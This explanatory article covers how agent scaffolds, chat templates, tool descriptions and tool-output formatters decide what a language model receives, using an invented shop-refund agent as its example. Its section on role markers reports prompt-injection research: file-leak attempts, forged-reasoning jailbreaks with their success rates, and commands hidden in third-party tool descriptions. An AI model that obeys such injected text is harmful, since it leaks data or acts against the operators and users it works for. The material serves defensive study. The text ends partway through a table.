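# How agent scaffolding and middleware determine what a language model sees

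## What a language model receives on each call

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence of tokens. It cannot open a file or look up an order by itself, so developers wrap software around it. The software passes the model a task, carries out any action requested in the output, and runs the model again with the result added to the input. The model and the software together make up an agent. The best-known agents are coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and others do research or answer customers' questions.

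The software around the model is called the scaffold or harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in the agent except the model. The harness builds the context, the full sequence of tokens that the model receives for one call. The maximum length of the context, called the context window, is a million tokens for a large current model such as Claude Fable 5. Within a run, the context is the model's only source of information about the task. If a payment has failed and nothing in the context reflects it, the model cannot take the failure into account.

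### No memory between calls

A call does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless software puts the earlier call's text into the new context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex scaffold resends the entire conversation with every request, which keeps requests "fully stateless".

Resending the earlier context on every call wastes network traffic. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 50,000 tokens and the fifty calls together send 1,275,000, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching, which lets the server reuse work it has already done when a new context begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. According to Bolin, cache hits make the computation needed to run the model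 grow linearly rather than quadratically.

Caching saves the server work, but it does not give the model memory, because the output still depends on the same tokens. OpenAI's interface also has an optional parameter that lets a client point to an earlier response instead of resending everything. Codex does not use it, partly because it would require OpenAI to store the conversation, which some customers have opted out of. Even with the parameter on, the model has to receive the earlier text again as tokens, which come from the provider's storage instead of the client's.

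The model retains nothing between calls, so a run can continue after the software running it fails. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the run's events in a log outside the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

### The agent loop

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write out the main program of a typical agent as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for the user, and the inner loop alternates between calling the model and running tools. They worked from the code of Codex and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose share the design. Lightly adapted, it looks like this:

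```
record = [instructions, tool descriptions]

loop:                                   # once per user message
    append the user's message to record
    repeat:                             # once per model call
        context  = A(record)            # build the context
        response = model(context)       # call the model
        append response to record
        for each tool call in response:
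            result = run(tool call)     # act on the world
            append result to record
    until response contains no tool calls
    show response to the user
```

When a Codex user types their first request, the model gets a system message, the tool descriptions and a set of general instructions. It then gets a description of what the agent may do on the machine, the user's standing instructions from various files, a note of the current directory and, finally, the request. OpenAI's server, not Codex, writes the system message and fixes the order of the first three items.

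The model then produces either a reply to the user or one or more tool calls. A tool call is only structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, such as `shell` with the command `cat README.md`. The scaffold reads it, runs the command, and appends the call and the output to the conversation, with a shared identifier linking them. Then it calls the model again. The inner loop stops when a response contains no tool call.

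Tirmazi and colleagues trace a short session in which a user asks Codex to fix a TypeError in `main.py`. On the first call, the model outputs a command to print the file. On the second, with the file now in its context, it outputs a patch, and on the third, a command to run the tests. The test output is so long that the scaffold has to shorten the conversation before the fourth call, a step known as compaction. On the third call, the model works from a transcript that contains the patch, not from a memory of writing it. If the scaffold had put a different patch in the transcript, the model would have continued from that one.

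### An invented example: one refund

Coding sessions get long, so a smaller, invented example will be easier to follow through the rest of the scaffolding. A shop runs a customer-service agent with two tools, `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`. The agent's instructions require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100. A customer writes that the headset from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

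The first context holds the instructions, the two tool descriptions and the customer's message, and the model outputs a call to look up order 4417. The result lists one $80 headset, delivered on 3 March. The second context holds all of this, and the model outputs a call to refund $80. The third context also includes the refund confirmation, and the model outputs a reply telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

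Five components handle these messages:

- The **scaffold** runs on the shop's computers. It runs the loop, builds each context and sends out the tool calls.
- The **middleware** sits between the scaffold and the tools. It can inspect, change, block or repeat what passes. Here it deletes the customer's card number from order data and blocks refunds above the limit.
- The **router** is an outside service that forwards the scaffold's requests to a model provider and brings back the responses.
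- The **model server** belongs to the provider. It turns each request into one token sequence, with markers for who said what, and runs the model.
- The **tool server** has access to the shop's orders and payments, and is the only component that can move money.

The refund request starts as text on the model server and passes through the router, the scaffold and the middleware before it reaches the tool server. The confirmation returns by the same route. At each hand-over, software other than the model can alter, delay or lose the message.

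### World, record, history and context

An agent run involves four separate things: what happened, what the log contains, the message history that lies between the log and the model, and what the model received. They are easy to treat as the same thing when the run goes well.

| | What it is | In the refund example, at the third call |
|---|---|---|
| World | The actual state of affairs | $80 has left the shop's account |
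| Record | The stored account of the run | Both tool calls with times, the raw order data, the middleware's deletion of the card number |
| Message history | The ordered messages from which the scaffold builds the next context | The instructions, the customer's message, two tool calls and two results, without the card number |
| Context | The tokens the model gets for this call | The tool descriptions and the history, or as much of the history as the scaffold includes |

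Some agent systems keep the full record of an interaction separate from the context they send to the model. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, explains how Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building agents, does this. A "session" stores every user message, reply, tool call, result, control signal and error. For each model call, an ordered series of small programs builds a "working context" from the session, which the toolkit discards afterwards. One of these programs drops irrelevant or incomplete events and the framework's internal noise, converts the remaining events into messages with the right roles, and writes them into the request. Anthropic's scaffold also separates the record from the context, and can fetch any slice of the stored log and transform it before the model receives it.

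The session can fairly be called the "ground truth", Lin's term, for what passed through the scaffold, but it can still be wrong about the world. If the payment in the refund example goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the session will contain only a timeout. Anthropic's service has a milder version of this problem. The agent's code runs in a container, a disposable computing environment, and if the container fails, the scaffold can start a new one from a standard recipe. A file that existed only in the failed container would be lost, but the session would still contain the step that created it.

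A developer with a complete log of a session may still be unable to read some of the model's context. Codex, for example, stores the model's earlier reasoning as encrypted text and sends it back with the next request for OpenAI's servers to decrypt.

### The assembly rule

The step from record to context can be put in one line. Let R_t be the record just before model call number t, and let A be the scaffold's assembly rule, the procedure that turns a record into a context. Then the context at that call is

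c_t = A(R_t), with |c_t| ≤ W,

where |c_t| is the length of the context in tokens and W is the context window.

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar formula earlier, C = A(c_1, …, c_n), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*. The components are instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions, memory, the state of the user or the world, and the user's request, and A formats and joins them. The survey contrasts this with the older practice of treating the context as one fixed string. Its formula describes a single context, whereas the version with R_t describes a whole run, in which the record grows at every step and the rule normally stays the same.

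R_t has to include everything that A reads, such as files of standing instructions, any long-term memory, and summaries from earlier in the run. The summaries matter because, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, deployed agents do not go back to the full transcript for every call. They carry the last shortened version forward and build on it. Strictly speaking, A also has to include any changes that the router and the model server make after the scaffold sends the request, such as the system message that OpenAI's server adds.

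For a given model with given settings, the probability of an output y depends on the record only through the context:

P(y | R_t) = P(y | A(R_t)).

So two scaffolds with identical records can get different behaviour from the same model. Suppose the customer in the refund example later asks which delivery date the shop had on file. One scaffold sends the whole history, so the date, 3 March, is in the context. Another replaces old tool results with a short placeholder to save space. Its record still contains the date, but the model has to look the order up again, report that the date is missing, or guess.

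When one agent hands a conversation to another in the Agent Development Kit, the developer can pass on the full contents of the first agent's working context or none of the earlier history. Even if the history is passed on, the toolkit may rewrite it. Lin explains that the second agent's model would otherwise mistake the first agent's messages for its own and hallucinate that it had performed those actions. The toolkit therefore presents them as background, tagged with the name of the agent they came from. Both agents work from the same session, but only the first agent's model sees those messages as its own.

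Limiting costs also affects what the model receives. If the working directory changes during a Codex conversation, correcting the earlier note about the directory would change the beginning of the context and invalidate the cache, so Bolin's team has Codex append a new note instead. The model then receives both notes and has to work out that the later one applies.

The equation also implies that a model cannot distinguish between two records that produce the same context. For example, two records might differ only in one tool result, which is "refund accepted" in the first and "refund refused" in the second. If a rule replaces this result with the same placeholder in both, the contexts are identical, and so are the probabilities of the model's next output. A more capable model could not tell the records apart either, because the rule removes the difference before the call begins. At most,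 it could output a tool call to check.

The scaffold does not choose everything the model receives. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the features of coding assistants by who decides what to load: the agent software at fixed moments, a person with a command, or the model. By outputting a call to read a file, the model can add the file's text to R_{t+1}. The scaffold still decides which tools to offer and how much of each result the model receives.

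### From prompt engineering to harness engineering

In the first few years of working with language models, people called wording their input "prompt engineering". Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that, at the end of 2024, many hoped million-token context windows would let developers include everything and leave the model to sort it out. But longer contexts brought their own failures, such as a false statement that enters early and that the model cannot disregard.

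The term "context engineering" spread in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, that preferred it to "prompt engineering", and Andrej Karpathy's reply in support. Willison thinks the term caught on because most people had come to hear "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot. Chase (2025), in *The rise of "context engineering"*, credits Lütke, Ankur Goyal and Walden Yan, and acknowledges that agent builders had already been doing this work for a year or two. Chase also argues that agents fail more often because context is missing or badly formatted than because the model is weak. That may well be right, but the post gives no measurements, and Chase's company, LangChain, sells tools for this work. In September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* described writing a prompt as a discrete task and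 selecting context as something that happens again at each call.

The term "harness engineering" followed in February 2026, at first with a narrower meaning. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, used it for the habit of changing an agent's instructions or building it a tool whenever it makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. Six days later, Lopopolo (2026) used the phrase in the title of an OpenAI post, *Harness engineering*, about a product for which Codex had written all the code. A Thoughtworks memo, also called *Harness Engineering*, notes that the post's text uses the word "harness" only once and suggests that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. The broad sense, in which the harness is the whole runtime around the model, comes more from a series of articles that Trivedy wrote at LangChain.

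Developers' practices have changed more slowly than the terms for them. *Loop Engineering* (2026) cites a study of five coding tools, which found that developers overwhelmingly write static instruction files for the context and rarely use the mechanisms that execute code. The study concluded that most harness engineering in open-source projects is still context engineering.

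## How messages and roles are turned into tokens

The scaffold in the refund example sends the model server a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. The server joins them into one token sequence using a rule called a chat template. The template is usually a short program that the model's developer publishes with the weights.

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it on conversations in a fixed layout. The layout uses control tokens, special vocabulary entries that mark where a message starts or which role it belongs to. There is no standard layout, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that two chat models may use different control tokens even if both come from the same base model. These tokens get their meaning only from training, so each model needs the layout it was trained on.

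### From a message list to a token sequence

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, use a layout called Harmony (OpenAI, 2025). Every message has a header and a body. One control token opens the message, another separates the header from the body, and a third closes it. The header gives the role and, for the model's own output, a channel, which is `analysis` for reasoning, `commentary` for most tool calls and `final` for answers to the user.

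Suppose the shop runs its agent on gpt-oss and the model has just looked up order 4417. The scaffold's list contains a system message with the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint, an assistant message with the tool call, and the tool result. The tool descriptions are in a separate field of the request. The template turns all this into the following sequence:

| Header | Body | Where it comes from |
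|---|---|---|
| `system` | The model's identity, today's date, the reasoning effort, the list of channels | The server |
| `developer` | The shop's instructions and the tool descriptions | The scaffold's system message and tools field |
| `user` | The complaint about the headset | The user message |
| `assistant`, channel `analysis` | The model's reasoning before the call | The assistant message, if the scaffold sent the reasoning back |
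| `assistant`, channel `commentary`, to `functions.look_up_order` | `{"order_id": "4417"}` | The assistant message |
| `functions.look_up_order`, to `assistant`, channel `commentary` | The order data | The tool result |
| `assistant` | Nothing yet | The template |

The last row is an unfinished message. The model continues the text from that point, so whatever it generates next counts as the assistant's.

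The shop's "system" message reaches the model under the `developer` role, because Harmony reserves the `system` role for general settings and built-in tools. The tool descriptions change too. The scaffold sent them as JSON, a common format for structured data, and the model receives something close to TypeScript source code:

```
namespace functions {

// Refunds an order to the original card.
type issue_refund = (_: {
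order_id: string,
// Amount in US dollars
amount: number,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

OpenAI advises developers to follow this style closely, down to the empty line after each function, because it makes tool calls more accurate.

### Where tool descriptions and results land

The position of a tool description can matter as much as its wording. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, ran gpt-oss-20b without tool descriptions and inferred from the tools it still called which ones OpenAI had used in training. When Mavrin described those tools in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts a developer's own functions, the model did not call them reliably. It called them reliably when the descriptions were in the system message. Given prompts to explore a code repository, it called a directory-listing tool 98.6% of the time with the descriptions in the system message, compared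 with 29.4% with no descriptions. Mavrin gives no figure for the developer message, so the size of the placement effect is unknown.

Formats differ more in how they mark tool results. In Harmony, a result has its own header with the tool's name. The template code posted on Hugging Face for Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, puts results in a *user* turn, and several results in a row share one turn. In an example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the result follows the call inside the model's own turn. Depending on the format, then, the outermost marker can label the same order data as coming from a tool, the customer or the model.

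A scaffold that builds its own token sequences should follow the layout the model was trained on, even if another seems more logical. In *Fix tool result format*, a note attached to a code change, a developer describes giving Qwen's tool results a separate role marker. The model ignored the results and kept repeating the same call. The developer's explanation is that the marker didn't appear in Qwen's training data. This is one person's anecdote, but it is consistent with how chat models learn their layout from training examples.

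### From generated text back to a tool call

The model's output is also tokens, so a parser has to find any tool call in the output and convert the call into a structured message. In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, the parser takes the generated text `{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 3, "b": 4}}`, enclosed between two tags, and returns an assistant message with no text and one structured call. In many interfaces the arguments are still a string after this step, so the scaffold has to parse them separately.

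The server also has to stop the model at the end of a tool call. Harmony marks this point with a control token, and the server should halt generation when it appears. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a faulty configuration that let a pre-release version continue past a complete tool call and make up the tool's result. The developers corrected the configuration before release. In the refund example, a model with this fault might invent a delivery date and a price before the shop's server had received the request.

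Qwen's *Function Calling* guide warns that models sometimes generate malformed calls that the parser can't read. Some servers then discard the call, while others may pass the text on as an ordinary answer, which ends the agent loop. In that case, a customer who had asked for a refund would receive a line of JSON, and the refund would not be issued.

A scaffold can also ask the model for a new response when the first is malformed. Mavrin's scaffold checks for about a dozen faults, such as a missing channel, an unknown tool, or a response with both a tool call and a final answer, and retries malformed calls up to ten times. Retrying is safe at this stage because no tool has run yet. Mavrin found that the model rarely broke the format once the scaffold used its native layout and the tools it was trained with.

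### The same model on different servers

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and each chooses its own serving software, template version and parser. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, began testing hosts after users complained about tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and counts how many of the resulting tool calls match the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments.

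In the test of 15 November 2025, every tool call from Kimi K2 0905 was valid on Moonshot's own service and on five other hosts. On six other systems, 72% to 76% of calls were valid. Groq's calls were all valid, but the model's decisions there about when to call a tool matched those on the official service less often than Moonshot considers acceptable. A host's results could also differ between models. On the same day, DeepInfra scored 100% on K2 0905 and 87% on K2 Thinking, a related model.

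Moonshot sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the reference, so it has an interest in these comparisons. They also don't identify causes. For that, the best evidence is vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, in which an engineer traces the failures of Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. At first the model made only 218 valid tool calls on the benchmark, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The parser was not the main problem, since the server registered only 248 attempted calls in total. The engineer found three faults:

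- The template only opens the assistant's turn if the server passes it a certain setting. For security reasons, vLLM passed only settings that the template function declared by name, and Kimi's function did not declare this one. The context therefore stopped after the user's message, with no error, and the model carried on in plain text.
- vLLM converted empty message text into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it printed the list itself, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, into the context.
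- Kimi expects identifiers such as `functions.search:0` on earlier tool calls. Some histories contained `search:0` instead, and the model imitated it with `search:2`. The parser looked for the full stop, failed to find one and threw away a valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming the identifiers before the model receives them.

After the fixes, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks these with constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating tokens naming an undeclared tool.

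The first two faults arose as the message list was converted into tokens, so a developer who inspected the scaffold's list would have found nothing wrong. The post recommends checking the final token sequence when a fault is hard to find, but many hosted services do not expose it.

Hosts also differ for reasons other than templates and parsers. Moonshot AI, in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant share of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. *DiFR* (2025) found that several hosts' outputs for Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a reference version. A different template could explain that, but so could heavy quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosted models in late 2025 and found differences in context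 length, supported interfaces and error messages. It is well established that hosts differ, but of the cases here, only the Kimi one quantifies the template and parser faults.

Mavrin's main result also suggests that the template affects performance. Common interfaces convert messages into a general format and back, and Mavrin suspected that this distorts gpt-oss's output. With a scaffold that wrote messages directly in Harmony and offered the tools from the model's training, the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, close to the 60.7% OpenAI had published. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a generic scaffold, the larger gpt-oss-120b had scored only 26%. Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

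### Reasoning blocks

Many models generate reasoning before an answer or a tool call. In the message list, this reasoning is a separate part of the assistant message. The scaffold can send it back with the next model call or leave it out, and the template may delete it even if it is sent.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) recommends including all the reasoning since the previous final answer in the next context if the last assistant message was a tool call. Once the model has given a final answer, the reasoning should be removed, though the tool calls can stay. Models like gpt-oss call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so removing it after each call would make the model continue without its earlier reasoning.

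Qwen3's template has a similar rule, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). It searches backwards for the last message from the actual user, keeps the reasoning after that message and removes any earlier reasoning. The search has to skip tool results because Qwen also puts those in user turns.

Suppose the model reasons that the headset cost $80, which is below the $100 limit, so the refund doesn't need a supervisor's approval. That reasoning stays in the context until the model tells the customer that the refund is on its way. If the customer then asks why nobody had to approve it, the next context will contain the order, the refund and the rule, but not the reasoning. The model can work out a good answer from those, but the answer won't be a report of its earlier reasoning, though it may read like one.

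Reasoning can also be lost by accident. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) notes that hosts have no agreed name for the field that holds it. Some use `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`, so a scaffold that works with one host may silently lose the reasoning on another. Moonshot's service now checks that scaffolds return the reasoning. Compaction can also remove reasoning, and a bug in Claude Code once removed it.

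Deleting old reasoning saves tokens, but it changes the middle of the context, so the server can't reuse its cached work from that point on. Some newer templates let the developer choose whether to keep old reasoning. *Why Prefix Cache Matters for Agents*, a blog post, reports that Qwen3.6 drops earlier reasoning by default but has a setting to keep it.

### Whether models respect role markers

Roles are also supposed to settle conflicts. OpenAI's guide to Harmony ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If an instruction in the order data contradicts the shop's rules, the model should follow the rules. This ranking fails in prompt injection, when the model treats text from a low-ranking source, such as a web page, as an instruction from a higher-ranking one.

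Earlier experiments moved instructions from one role to another and often found that the output stayed the same. The model may have misidentified the source of the text, or it may have identified the source correctly but not applied the ranking of roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to distinguish these explanations by examining the models' internals.

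The researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They ran these through a model, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token) and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from those activations. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. The trained probe gives a probability for each role for any new token.

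The first test of the probe used a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83% with all markers removed and was 85% again with the whole conversation inside user markers, where the probability of "user" was only 2%. The probe's output followed the style of the text rather than the markers, even though its training had given it no style to learn from.

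They then tested four models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 200 real conversations. Text written by users still got a "user" probability of 76% to 88% inside tool markers, and the "tool" probability never exceeded 20%.

These probabilities also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the malicious request the same and varied the wording around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe gave the request the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% when it gave the highest. In another experiment, they combined harmful requests with passages that imitated a model's reasoning. About 60% of these attacks succeeded across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all standard attacks. When the researchers rewrote the passages to make the same argument in a different style, the success rate fell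 from 61% to 10%.

This is strong evidence that style can outweigh markers, but the paper's claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representations) goes too far. The probe could be trained only because markers leave a detectable trace when the text is identical. Markers also had some effect on user text. In one model, tool markers lowered the "user" probability from 99.7% to 88%. The rewriting experiment shows that style causes the attacks to succeed, but not that it does so through the representation the probe measures. Showing that would require changing the activations directly while leaving the text alone. The researchers also could not probe the GPT-5 models or o4-mini, because their weights are not public.

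### Training models to rank instructions by role

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking of roles. The basic argument for this is that role markers affect a model only through training. If a model gives the `user` marker too little weight compared with the style of the text, training it on more examples where the two conflict seems like the obvious remedy.

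Ye and colleagues' own baselines suggest that existing training blocks most ordinary attacks, which makes it well worth having in a deployed model. Standard attacks on the six models succeeded at most 4% of the time. When the researchers hid an ordinary injection in a web page, the agents complied in 0% to 2% of cases, except for gpt-oss-20b, which complied in 26%.

Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns rather than correct perception of roles. They cite work in which human attackers who could adapt their attempts eventually succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. They also cite a study in which models trained to separate roles had learned a shortcut based on the position of the text. They argue that memorisation also makes models less useful. A model that can't identify its own reasoning has to treat any text that resembles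 reasoning as a possible attack, including its own. A model that flags every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its actual user.

The argument against memorisation is convincing, but training might still be able to teach roles properly. Training examples could pair the same text with different roles, so that only the marker determines the right response, much as the probe's training data did. Researchers could then use probes, as Ye and colleagues suggest, to check whether the training had changed how the model represents roles or had only added more patterns to recognise. Other groups are working on the markers instead, for example by adding a role signal to every token rather than only at the start of a message.

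Developers keep building on role separation in the meantime. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for robots and smart toys with the product's rules in a separate developer message. Their examples include users who change their minds while the rules stay the same, and they excluded runs in which the agent broke a rule, even if it corrected itself. The model scored 77.44 on BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool use, ahead of the models they compared it with. But that benchmark doesn't measure whether the model resists an instruction in a tool result, so it can't settle the disagreement.

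The shop doesn't need an answer to enforce its refund limit, because the middleware applies the limit regardless of who the model identifies as the sender of the request.

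## Instructions, tool descriptions and tool outputs

When the complaint about order 4417 reaches the model, the context already contains the shop's instructions and two tool descriptions. A coding agent starts with much more. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code and 11,400 in Codex before the user's first message. Users add to this with instruction files, connected services and stored notes.

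| Input | Who writes it | When it enters | How long it stays | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The scaffold's developer | First call | Every call | 4,100 in Claude Code, 6,100 in Codex |
| Project instruction files | The user or their team | First call, or when the agent opens a matching file | Usually the whole run | Length of the files |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of the scaffold and of any connected tool server | First call, or after a search | Usually the whole run | 8,700 for Claude Code's 18 tools, 5,300 for Codex's 21; over 100,000 with many servers |
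| Retrieved documents | Anyone | When the scaffold or the model fetches them | Until compaction | Length of the excerpt |
| Stored memories | The model or a background program, sometimes the user | First call, or after a search | Until compaction, but the stored copy outlasts the run | Length of the notes |
| Reminders | The scaffold's developer or the user | At a fixed event or interval | Until compaction | Length of the text |

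### Standing instructions, memories and reminders

In July 2026, Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. The old prompt had strict rules. One was to write no code comments by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code. Some of the old rules were meant to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, and an average score on coding tasks might not reveal a small increase in those.

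Instructions from different authors can also conflict. Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first.

Project instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, hold a team's conventions. Claude Code loads the main file at the start of every session. According to *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, a team can also tie a rule to certain file types, so that the rule enters the context only after the agent loads a file of that type. A skill is a folder of instructions on one subject. Its short description enters the context at the start of the session, and the model can load the rest when a task needs it.

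Many applications search an index of documents before the model call and paste the closest matches into the context. Agents increasingly keep only file paths or links in the context, and the model fetches what it needs with a tool call. Anthropic notes that this is slower but avoids relying on an out-of-date index.

Memories are notes from earlier sessions. Claude Code used to rely on users to save them and now saves them automatically. Irrelevant memories can do harm, and Breunig keeps memory off in chatbots because the model mixes up notes about work with notes about a project with a child.

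Reminders are text that the scaffold adds during a run. For example, Codex appends a note when the working directory changes. Claude Code also lets users attach scripts, called hooks, to fixed events such as file edits. Earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context, which is one reason to repeat an instruction late in a run. Anthropic says it could delete such repetition from the prompts for its newer models.

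All this text costs money on every call, even with caching. Park and colleagues write the price of one call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O,

where R, W, U and O are the numbers of tokens read from the cache, written to it, sent uncached and generated, and each p is the matching price. With their prices for Claude Opus 5.5, storing Claude Code's opening 12,800 tokens costs about 7 cents. Each later call reads them again for about 0.3 cents. Over 84 calls, the average in one public collection of real sessions, the total comes to roughly 30 cents. The same arithmetic applies to everything else in the context, and in long sessions cache reads made up as much as 73% of the cost.

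### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

The shop's developers wrote both of its tool descriptions, but many agents use tools from other companies. Most of these connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The scaffold runs a small client program for each tool server. The client fetches each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments from the server. The scaffold copies these into the tools field of its request to the model and passes each of the model's tool calls to the right server.

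A company the user has never dealt with may therefore write part of the model's instructions, and a malicious one can hide commands there. MCP also does not specify how much of this text the model should receive. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing implementations put the full schemas and outputs into the context.

Several groups have measured the result. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives counts for a typical set of five workplace services. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) covers PayPal's internal catalogue, and *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) covers a set of tools for managing cloud networks. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a drone controller that runs small models on a laptop.

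| Tool set | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal's catalogue | Over 1,700 | 140,200 | About 80 |
| Drone controller | 98 | About 23,000 | About 235 |
| Cloud networking | 120 | 56,000 to 166,000, depending on the model | About 470 to 1,380 |
| Five workplace services | 58 | About 55,000 | About 950 |

The number of tools doesn't reliably predict how many tokens they take up. In Anthropic's example, Slack's 11 tools take up about 21,000 tokens, nearly as many as GitHub's 35 tools.

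This matters less when the context window is larger. PayPal's catalogue fills 70% of a 200,000-token window but would fill only 14% of the million tokens that a large current model accepts. The drone controller's tools took up 60% to 73% of its models' 32,768-token windows, and 39 of the 98 tools were never called in a scored trial.

Even when everything fits, a long list of tools makes it harder for the model to choose. In the cloud study, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the schemas took up more of the context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, reports that selection gets worse at 30 to 50 tools. The page doesn't give the measurements behind that range, so it is unclear whether it applies to the newest models.

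The advice on writing tool descriptions has changed too. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that adding sample calls to them raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. By July 2026, it was advising against examples for its newest models and recommending clearer argument names and options instead. It said examples narrow what the model tries, but published no figures to support this.

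### Loading tools on demand

The usual way to handle a large tool set is to leave most tool descriptions out of the context until the model needs them. In Anthropic's version, the scaffold still sends every description with each request but marks some as deferred. The server keeps the deferred ones out of the context and gives the model a search tool. When the model outputs a search, such as "weather", the server looks for matches in the tools' names, descriptions and arguments. By default, it adds up to five full descriptions at that point in the conversation. The beginning of the context doesn't change, so the cache remains valid. The added tools stay available in later turns.

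In Anthropic's late 2025 tests with a library of more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On evaluations with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are internal figures from Anthropic, which sells the feature, though the cloud study's results are in the same direction. The gain was much smaller for the newer model and could be smaller still for the models of late 2026.

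Other scaffolds use variations on this idea. *Harness Engineering* found that Hermes, an open-source agent, switches to tool search only when the schemas of connected tools would exceed 10% of the context window. OpenCode has an experimental mode that replaces the whole MCP catalogue with one tool for running scripts that the model writes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a summary of the available servers, which reduced the share of the context budget that MCP tools use at the start from 40% to under 5%.

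The drawback is that the model may not find a tool that exists. Suppose the shop had hundreds of tools, deferred most of them, and named the refund tool `post_reversal`, with the description "Posts a ledger reversal". A search for "refund" would return an empty list, just as it would if there were no refund tool, so the model might tell the customer that it cannot issue refunds. Anthropic recommends listing the categories of tools in the system prompt. Claude Code goes further and loads the names of deferred tools at the start, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

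### How a tool's output becomes text

A tool usually produces data, such as database rows or a web page. A piece of code called a formatter turns the data into the text that the model receives. The formatter's developer decides what to leave out and how to describe the rest.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied formatters in a research assistant for a historical archive. One tool fetched at most 20 documents, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)" even when 4,772 matched. The tool had worked correctly, but nothing in its output indicated that more documents matched.

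Jeffries tested four kinds of misleading output by giving models the same result in the original wording and in a corrected one. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each answered every case five times in each wording. The main results cover 32 cases:

| What the original wording left out | Answers with a false or unsupported claim, original wording | Corrected wording |
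|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of a text | 100% | 8% |
| More results existed | 62% | 0% |
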